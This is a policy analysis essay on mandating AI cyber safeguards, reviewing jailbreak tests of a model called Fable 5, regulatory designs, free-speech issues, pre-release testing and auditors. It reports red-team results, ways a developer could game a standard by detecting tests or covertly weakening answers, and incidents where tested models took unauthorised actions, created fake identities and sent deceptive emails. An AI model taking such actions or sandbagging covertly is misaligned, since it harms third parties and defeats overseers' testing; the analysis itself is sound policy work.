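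Cunningham and colleagues addressed this gap in January 2026 by having people attack several designs, including one cheap enough for everyday use. The testers were asked to get the model to answer eight weapons questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that produced answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of normal traffic refused |
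|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. A probe needs little computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. In an example with openly available models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The final design sent about 5.5% of traffic to its second stage, which needs more computation. If the older design still added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, the final one would add less than 1%, although the models involved were different.

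The improvement in false positives is less clear. The researchers compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of real traffic with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer designs refused slightly less than the final one. These rates also include any harmful requests that the classifiers correctly blocked.

Robustness probably improved, but the evidence is weak. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. If the final design were no better than the oldest one, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, so the discovery rates are not strictly comparable.

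No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final design. However, experts outside the reward programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers in sequence. People with more time or better tools may therefore find jailbreaks that paid volunteers miss.

All of these tests concerned weapons of mass destruction. Few people have a harmless reason to ask how to scale up production of a restricted chemical, but programmers routinely ask about security flaws. A cyber classifier is therefore likely to block more harmless requests for the same level of protection. This makes a refusal rate measured on weapons questions a poor guide to Fable 5's refusal rate.

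### Fable 5's safeguards at launch

Fable 5's cyber classifiers worked well when nobody was trying to get past them. Anthropic ran the model on ExploitBench, the set of flaws in Chrome's V8 software that CAISI also uses. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps. Long attacks can start with ordinary programming, so the model had often worked for some time before the system stopped it.

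Anthropic and outside testers also tried to defeat the safeguards. They used tasks that Anthropic's older models could usually complete, so that a failure would show the safeguards had worked rather than that the task was too hard. Most outside testers attacked Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards, instead of Fable 5.

| Test | Model attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts; no universal jailbreak, two that worked on one task each |
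| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, none successful |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreak; some jailbreaks for individual tasks, including one that took five days to adapt |
| 10a Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No success in about 20 hours |
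| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | Partial success within days |

UK AISI produced the most informative independent result because it tested the final safeguards and chose its own methods. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably complete a long one. They were still testing when Fable 5 came out. UK AISI warned that the short test could not be used to compare the strength of these safeguards with others, because the institute had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

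Another outside partner reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. UK AISI got the model to answer such requests within hours by developing a new jailbreak. A perfect score against known jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will withstand skilled attackers.

The bug bounties probably overstate the protection too. Anthropic acknowledges that participants could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Its own automated attacker could go back, as a real attacker might, and completed 5% of tasks. Anthropic does not regard this as a serious weakness, because some of those tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

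At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% in the 2026 study, which counted individual requests. A classifier that flags 0.05% of requests at random would interrupt about 5% of sessions with 100 requests each, and long coding sessions can easily contain that many. Anthropic's figure covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as cybersecurity, and it includes requests that the classifiers were right to block.

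The system card also reports that Fable 5 refused between 0.01% and 0.49% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, depending on how users accessed it. The requests covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, so these rates are a poor measure of how often the cyber classifiers interrupt programmers. Requests that Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place may also not have been counted as refusals.

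Fable 5's cyber safeguards probably add little computing cost, since they use the same design of a probe followed by a classifier. Staff time was a larger investment. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

### The classifier added in June 2026

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in "over 99% of cases". The company trained the classifier specifically to block that behaviour, so a high score is unsurprising. Sharma and colleagues tested their improved system on jailbreaks that were not in its training data, which is a harder test.

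The figure does not show what share of all harmful requests the classifier catches, whether a small change to the technique would make it work again, or how the classifier performs against unrelated jailbreaks. FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak in July and did not find one, which gives some reassurance on the last point. In the remaining cases, fewer than 1%, Anthropic says the model may give information not detailed enough to help an attacker. Outsiders would need to see those answers to judge this claim.

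The report that CAISI found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" also comes only from Anthropic, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* presents the phrase as the researchers' own description. Even if the report is accurate, it does not show how much the new classifier helped, because the praise covers both the old and the new safeguards. It would also mean that the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that officials had criticised when defending the export order.

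When it announced the change, Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no figure for the increase. Even a small increase can be noticeable in long sessions. If the share of flagged requests rose from 0.05% to 0.1%, the share of 100-request sessions with at least one interruption would rise from about 5% to almost 10%.

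When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5's previous ones. It also described the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the drop may reverse the increase in June. Some of it also comes from a change in the rules. Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though it still sends requests to write exploits to a weaker model.

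The new safeguards still limit what customers can do. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Some of this gap may be chance, but Anthropic says passing tasks to weaker models probably lowered Fable 5.1's scores. In the new models' system card, Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model, and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

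In June, Amazon's researchers mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic released a classifier to block their technique, but two months later it allowed a more capable model to do this kind of work for ordinary users. This fits Moussouris' view that the researchers had asked for routine defensive help. It does not prove that the June restriction was unnecessary, because other models also improved over the summer and defenders had more time to fix flaws. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to block less.

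## Requiring a developer to adopt a stricter classifier

Anthropic built its new classifier while the export order kept Fable 5 offline. A government could instead require a stricter classifier while the model stays in use. The government would have to decide how to word the requirement, find a legal basis for it and keep checking the result as long as the model is on the market.

### Three ways to write the requirement

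Officials could require a specific technology, such as one classifier that runs on every request and another that runs on every answer. An inspector could easily check compliance by looking at the system's design. But a developer could install both classifiers and set their thresholds so high that they catch very little. Designs also change quickly. A rule written in early 2025 could have tied developers to this pair of classifiers, even though Anthropic had a much cheaper design about a year later.

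A performance standard sets the required result and leaves the method to the developer. It combines a minimum catch rate, which is the share of harmful requests the system must block, with a maximum false-positive rate. Without the second limit, a classifier could meet the standard by blocking everything. Testers measure both rates on requests that the developer has not seen. Executive Order 12866, a 1993 order on federal rulemaking, favours performance objectives over prescribed methods where they are feasible. Writing thousands of realistic requests and agreeing on which ones are harmful could take months, so an agency without a test set ready could not use this approach in an emergency.

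A repair order covers one reported flaw and sets a deadline. It suits a case like the Amazon jailbreak, where officials can attach the report and name the behaviour they want blocked. The developer may respond by blocking the examples in the report without fixing the underlying weakness. A short deadline also encourages overblocking, since widening what a classifier blocks is quicker than making it more precise. Anthropic's June classifier overblocked. Officials can reduce both problems by testing variations of the reported technique and by setting a second, later deadline for bringing false positives back down.

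Repair orders are therefore better for urgent flaws, and performance standards are better for a lasting duty that applies to every developer.

### A sample standard and how to game it

The following performance standard is invented:

The developer must block at least 95% of the harmful cyber requests in CAISI's secret test set and no more than 0.5% of the harmless requests. The set contains 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests. A request counts as blocked if the system refuses it or sends it to a weaker model.

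Suppose 950 of the harmful requests are plain and 50 use skilled jailbreaks. A classifier that stops every plain request and none of the jailbreaks scores exactly 95%. Suppose also that only 40 of the harmless requests come from security workers, while the rest concern recipes, emails and ordinary programming. The same classifier could block all 40 and still have a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The developer would pass even though the classifier blocks security workers and lets skilled attackers through.

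Separate limits for each group would fix much of this. For example, CAISI could require the system to stop at least 80% of the jailbreaks and block no more than 5% of the harmless security requests. CAISI would also need people to attack the system directly, because a fixed list cannot include attacks that someone invents to beat this particular classifier.

The definition of "blocked" leaves another gap. A developer could let a request through but have the model give a deliberately weaker answer. This would not count as a false positive, even though the user would not get the full help. The standard should therefore count any deliberate reduction in quality as blocking.

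A developer could also detect the test and behave better during it. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an official emissions test. CAISI could make detection harder by spreading its requests over many ordinary accounts and several weeks.

### Who could order a stricter classifier

No federal statute expressly lets an agency order an AI developer to install or tighten a classifier. The Export Control Reform Act comes closest, because it lets the Commerce Department attach conditions to an export licence. The department could have offered Anthropic a licence for Fable 5 on condition that the company adopt a better classifier, but its authority to do so depends on the disputed claim that using a hosted model is an export.

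The FTC can obtain orders against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. In 2023 it settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement banned the company from using such systems for surveillance for five years. The FTC could similarly seek better safeguards from an AI developer, but it would first have to allege a violation, and a jailbreak alone is not a violation. The order would also have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to make its data security "reasonable" because the order did not define that standard. An order to adopt a "stricter" classifier might fail for the same reason, while one with numerical limits would be easier to defend.

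Other laws give the government less authority to require a stricter classifier. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose the safeguards. Courts have also become less willing to let agencies read old statutes broadly. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret ambiguous statutes without deferring to the agency, and the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The EU, by contrast, has empowered the Commission to request mitigation.

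Congress had not filled this gap by early December 2026, though advocacy groups, experts and even industry leaders were urging it to act (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Several proposals would let officials stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would allow Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Under a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own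 AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

A power to "restrict" a model might let officials require a better classifier, but only when the danger was already extreme. On the public evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would not have been extreme enough to qualify. If Congress passed only these emergency powers, officials could not force a developer to fix an ordinary flaw.

### How the June fix came about

Anthropic's June classifier resulted from negotiations under the export order. The June 12 letter cited laws on foreign military intelligence but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report published by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It therefore gave Anthropic no technical standard to meet. While the order was in force, an administration official told Fox Business that talks about fixing the vulnerabilities were under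 way (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* describes the result as an agreement reached after weeks of negotiation. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". It is unclear whether officials demanded the classifier or Anthropic offered it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three commitments in the June 30 letter, which are general and do not mention a classifier. Commerce can still reimpose the order, so Anthropic has a strong reason to keep officials satisfied even without a written standard.

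Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the order but said the administration's AI policy illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking." Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off. A law allowing repair orders would also need such standards, but it would let officials get a flaw fixed without first taking the model offline.

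### The free-speech objection

A cyber classifier blocks many answers that are legal to give. Explaining how a software flaw works is not a crime, and security researchers often do it publicly. A developer can choose not to give such explanations, but a government that orders it to refuse may violate the First Amendment.

EFF, a digital rights group, compares restrictions on AI models to the export controls on encryption software that it challenged in the 1990s. Courts in those cases recognised that computer code can be protected speech. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* applies a similar argument to the June classifier. It was published by SpeechMap, a project that measures which topics AI models refuse to discuss, and SpeechMap acknowledges in the essay that Fable 5 helped draft it. A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before publication, and American courts usually reject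 such measures. The essay argues that people increasingly write with AI, so a block at the writing stage can prevent a text from existing. It compares this to the old licensing of printing presses, which left everyone free to speak but controlled the means of reaching a large audience.

The comparison is limited because a user whose request Fable 5 blocks can still write the text alone, ask another company's model or read the answer from Opus 4.8. The objection is strongest when a classifier blocks explanations and weakest when it blocks working exploit code, because the government can argue that the code is a tool for breaking into computers. If courts decide that a model's answers are protected speech, an order that caps false positives and names narrow categories will be easier to defend than a general demand for stricter filtering.

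The constitutional problem remains when the government negotiates in private. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had used notices hinting at prosecution to press distributors to stop selling certain books. But users may find it hard to prove that officials caused a restriction. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court rejected a case about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that officials had probably caused the platforms to restrict their posts. SpeechMap describes the same difficulty with Fable 5, where outsiders cannot tell which restrictions Anthropic chose and which ones officials wanted. It asks the government to publish its demands, the authority for them and the standard it applied. A written order under a statute would provide much of this and give the company and its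 users something to challenge in court.

SpeechMap also predicted that Anthropic could no longer meaningfully loosen its cyber safeguards. This now looks too pessimistic, because two months later the company allowed Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities. It is not publicly known whether Commerce agreed to the change first.

### Testing over time

To measure how much a new classifier improves on the old one, testers need to run the same requests on both. A 99% catch rate is a large improvement if the old classifier caught 50%, but a small one if it caught 98%. Neither Anthropic nor CAISI has published such a comparison for the June classifier. CyberScoop also reported Anthropic's "over 99%" for the Amazon technique as "99.9%". In 1,000 attempts, "over 99%" allows up to nine successes, while "99.9%" allows only one.

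A system that really catches 94% of harmful requests would still pass the sample standard's 95% test by chance about one time in ten. If the developer could take five fresh tests and submit the best result, it would have about a 40% chance of passing. The agency should therefore count every attempt or require a score somewhat above 95%.

The agency has to test again when the model or the classifier changes. A new model produces different activations, so a probe that worked on the old one may fail. Changing a threshold takes moments and can have as much effect as retraining. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office implementing that bill would have to define a "substantial modification" to a model. That definition should include changes to classifier settings. A short automated test could follow every update, and human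 attackers could test each new model and each redesigned classifier.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests. Fable 5.1 had already reduced interruptions from the cyber safeguards by about 60%. If the two figures measured the same thing, only 16% of the original interruptions would remain. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as the previous ones. This may be true, but outsiders would have to repeat the earlier attacks to confirm it.

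Someone also has to hold the test set. If the developer holds it, it can train the classifier on the test cases. CAISI would be more independent, unless its parent department, Commerce, had ordered the fix. It would also have to secure a collection of working attacks. An outside laboratory has no ties to Commerce but may depend on the developer for money or access. CAISI and UK AISI could each write part of the set, so that neither could choose all the test cases.

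Even a well-guarded set of test questions loses its secrecy once testers use it, because every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers and the developer can find the questions in its logs. The agency can write new questions for each round and forbid the developer to train on old ones. Running the system on government computers would keep the questions secret, but the agency would then need a copy of the main model as well, because a probe cannot work without it. Guarding that copy against theft might be harder than replacing the questions.

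### Effects on defensive security work

Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, because both want to find a flaw, whether to exploit it or fix it. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported on the open letter against the export order when it had 126 signatures. The signatories described Fable's existing protections as "aggressive" and wanted restrictions only "to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety. Many of them run or work for security companies that benefit from access to strong models, but those companies also know how defenders use the models. CyberScoop independently notes that, before Anthropic tightened the classifier, some security professionals had complained about blocks on routine defensive work.

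The loss depends on how much better the blocked model is than its replacement. Anthropic tested whether its models could find 1,829 flaws that researchers had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Fable 5.2 sends blocked cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, so its users may lose more than this difference. Anthropic ran the test itself, and some of the flaws may have been in the models' training data.

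Vetted access can return some of this help to defenders. Organisations can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic also lets enterprise customers outside the programme use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. Claude Security restricts what customers can do with the model, so Anthropic doesn't have to vet them as thoroughly.

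Neither route helps every defender. A student, an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software may not belong to an eligible organisation. A company under attack cannot wait weeks for approval. Vetting can fail when criminals steal an approved account, set up a plausible front company or recruit an employee. The developer also decides who counts as a defender, and it might favour large customers. A government that requires a stricter classifier could also require the developer to decide on applications by a deadline, explain refusals and offer a route for individuals.

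If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the June classifier probably had little benefit. But requiring it would have disrupted users much less than 18 days without the model, because they could have continued all work that the classifier did not block. A repair order with a false-positive limit is therefore a reasonable response to a flaw of uncertain severity. The case for a permanent requirement is weaker, because it would keep blocking defenders' legitimate work long after attackers had found other tools.

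### Why users need to know about a block

Users can work around a block only if they know about it. Anthropic at first hid safeguards in Fable 5 that deliberately weakened the model's answers about frontier AI development, such as building systems to train large models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the limits caused a backlash within hours of the launch. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, said losing access to tools for his work "in an under the table fashion" was appalling.

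*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction: enforcing its ban on using Claude to build competing models, and protecting national security, for example by preventing foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the notices but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

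Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Most users would never encounter them, but they could affect much of one AI researcher's work. A hidden cyber classifier would have the same uneven effect. If a hospital's security team asked for a code review and received a deliberately weakened answer, it might conclude that the code was safe. If the team were told that the answer had been limited, it could use another tool or apply for vetted access. Such notices also help regulators, because users cannot report false positives they do not see.

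Visible blocks help attackers test different wordings, so a mandate could limit what the developer must disclose. The developer would have to tell the user that it blocked the request, give the broad category and name the model that answered instead, but would not have to reveal the score or the words that triggered the block. SpeechMap found that notices in the consumer app were vaguer than those for software developers, so a mandate should cover both.

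### Models with public weights

A classifier mandate fails for models with public weights because the classifier is a separate system, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. A government could require cloud companies to add a classifier when they offer an open-weight model to customers, but it could not supervise private copies. Developers can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can retrain it to comply.

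A mandate would therefore mostly burden developers that keep their weights private. Defenders blocked by a closed model might switch to a Chinese open-weight one, and attackers could do the same. Security leaders made this argument about the June order. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) summarises their warning that the ban disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with GLM-5.2. A classifier mandate would have a smaller effect than the ban because it would block only some requests.

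A government could make the mandate fairer by applying it only to abilities that the best open-weight models lack. Officials would drop each requirement once anyone could download a model that did the same task as well and as cheaply. Closed developers would then not have to maintain a safeguard that no longer achieved much, though the public would still not be protected from the open-weight model.

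Fairness between closed developers is easier to achieve because officials can apply the same test to all of them. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans in June to impose similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. A repair order can reasonably single out one company only if officials have tried the technique on rival models and those models' safeguards held.

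## Early government testing, limited release and outside auditors

A safety classifier limits what a model will answer after release. Officials can also test a model before release, restrict its first users to organisations they trust, or get the developer to hire an outside auditor. The US government tried all of these in 2026, mostly by request, but after June 12 developers knew that Commerce could respond to a refusal with an export order.

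### Testing before release

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the export order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking abilities reach a threshold on a classified benchmark. The National Security Agency (NSA) director decides which models qualify. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

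*White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026), relaying a CNN report from May, describes a draft that set a 90-day review window, while companies wanted about 14 days. The 30 days in the final order come before release to the trusted partners, though many accounts describe them as coming before public release. If those partners then had access two weeks before the public, the public would receive the model up to 44 days after the government did.

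The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the disclaimer did not prevent Commerce from using export controls against Anthropic.

The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold for covered models is classified and that officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) says the framework reportedly applies to closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. Officials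 reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, which is sensible because an early version may lack the safeguards that reviewers need to test. Axios adds that during the review the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access.

CAISI already tests models under separate agreements. MeriTalk reports that CAISI announced the first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Meta was not among the five companies, and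 in late June Moon reported in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (2026) that officials were pressing it to submit its models for review.

Government testers can learn things that a developer cannot. OpenAI argues that no company can replicate the federal government's access to classified intelligence, its expertise in defending against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, or its secure computing facilities. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so outsiders can rarely tell whether testing changed a release.

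Fable 5 is the only case with a known outcome, and it is not encouraging. People on Anthropic's side say the government tested the model before its release, yet officials issued the export order three days after the launch. If they are right, either the testers missed the weakness that Amazon found, or the officials who issued the order gave the test results little weight. More testing time might have helped the testers find the weakness, but it would not have made officials give the results more weight. The executive order does not address that second problem either. It specifies neither what officials should do when a test goes badly nor when a developer may release a model that has passed.

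The main drawback is delay. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a 30-day wait uses up between a seventh and a quarter of a closed developer's lead. The loss is smaller if the developer would have spent those weeks on its own tests anyway, but it could be larger if the limits on employees' access keep engineers from fixing the flaws that reviewers find. According to Nolan, smaller developers also worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models to open-weight ones, which the framework leaves out.

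Testing can also cause harm. In July, UK AISI ran cybersecurity evaluations of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cyber classifiers switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and it is building network controls and live monitoring to catch them earlier. US agencies will need similar precautions if they test models without safeguards. They will also need to protect the information they collect, since the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

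It is unclear whether CAISI has enough staff and money for this work, because current figures for both are not readily available. The executive order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service says the resources for technical work such as the benchmark remain unclear. If five developers each released four covered models a year and every review took 30 days, agencies would have about 1.6 reviews under way on average. In practice, the reviews would bunch together. Officials dealt with Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber between June 9 and July 21, 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

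In September the administration reportedly asked developers to let US agencies test new models before UK AISI does. This would fit the executive order, which puts the government's review ahead of other partners' access. A month earlier, it was still unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If UK AISI has to wait for the American review, developers will have to delay their launches or give the British testers less time. Losing even a few days could mean missing real weaknesses, because UK AISI got partly past Fable 5's final safeguards in only days. The two governments could avoid the problem by testing models together, as they did with Kimi K3.

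### Limited release

A limited release gives a model to a small group of users before everyone else. On June 26, 2026, the US government used this measure with two developers, as a legal requirement for Anthropic and a request to OpenAI.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic included an annex listing the organisations that could use Mythos 5 without an export licence. Axios reported that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a model ends up with someone other than its approved user, and that Lutnick had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic then began restoring access for the listed organisations.

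OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that, at the government's request, it would start with a "small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news". It is unclear whether officials could reject any partners. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8, and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day.

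| | Mythos 5 list | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 26 to June 30 | June 26 to July 9 |
| Length | 4 days | 13 days |
| Basis | Export licence requirement | Government request |
| Who could use the model | Organisations that Commerce approved | Partners whose names OpenAI gave the government |
| Published evidence of reduced risk | None known | None known |

Commerce's list stopped being compulsory when the department withdrew the export order, but Anthropic still restricts access to Mythos 5 by its own choice.

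Both limits reduced the number of people who could misuse the models, but it is much less certain that they prevented any attacks. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, so attackers had another very capable model to try for the last eight days of the GPT-5.6 preview. The preview could still have helped defenders by giving them almost two weeks to find and fix flaws before the public got the model. OpenAI or its partners could show that it did by publishing the number of flaws they fixed in that time.

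A preview can also uncover jailbreaks, but only if the partners look for them. Organisations that officials trust will mostly use a model for ordinary work, which reveals little about how well it resists attack. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days because they were testing them. If Anthropic had first released Fable 5 to Amazon and a few other companies and asked them to attack it, those companies might have found the technique before the public had access.

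Anyone not on the list loses access, including security researchers without a large employer. Checking who qualifies also affects privacy. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the export order. According to Axios, OpenAI had said the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable.

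Choosing who gets early access also gives officials power. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives its own party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other party. The executive order has no rule against this.

A limited release is more worthwhile when the approved users account for more of the model's value. In the invented figures used earlier, a shutdown costs 30 a day, and a patch costs 3 a day and leaves 20% of the expected harm. Suppose a limited release leaves 5% of the harm. If the approved users account for half of the model's value, the limit costs 15 a day, and it has the lowest total of cost and remaining harm when the expected harm is between 80 and 300 a day. If they account for only a fifth, it costs 24 a day and never has the lowest total. The measure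 therefore suits a specialised model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers mainly to defenders, better than a general product like GPT-5.6.

### Outside auditors

On September 29, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the one-page document, in which the companies commit to four layers of control:

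- Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and makes sure the company acts on them.

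At a December 3 meeting with officials, the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to announce by then how they will introduce the controls, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for these controls in place by January 31, 2027. The White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by January 31 to review their compliance.

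The accord names no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also gives auditors no stated right to read raw logs, interview staff or try the model without its safeguards, so each company will have to negotiate access with the auditor it hires. The limits on the period and scope of the Hugging Face review showed that these terms matter.

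The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the clause reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". A classifier with too high a threshold can operate as intended and still miss many attacks. To give real assurance, the auditor would also have to judge whether the threshold is right.

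If a company fails an audit, its board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. The accord does not require the auditor to inform the government or the public. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The December announcement, as Reuters reported it, also set no consequence for missing a deadline.

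Mondaq compares the arrangement to the independent audits of banks and listed companies, but American financial audits have stronger legal backing. A public oversight board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and those firms may not sell certain other services to the companies they audit. The White House accord has no equivalent safeguards, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to avoid harsh findings. State laws may fill part of the gap. Crowell & Moring reports that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors and that Illinois requires safety audits.

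Auditors could still find problems that a government test before release would miss. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Anthropic's model submitted false visa applications while the company was testing it. A 30-day review just before launch would come too late to prevent incidents like these, but an auditor who checks a developer's controls throughout training might notice that they are inadequate.

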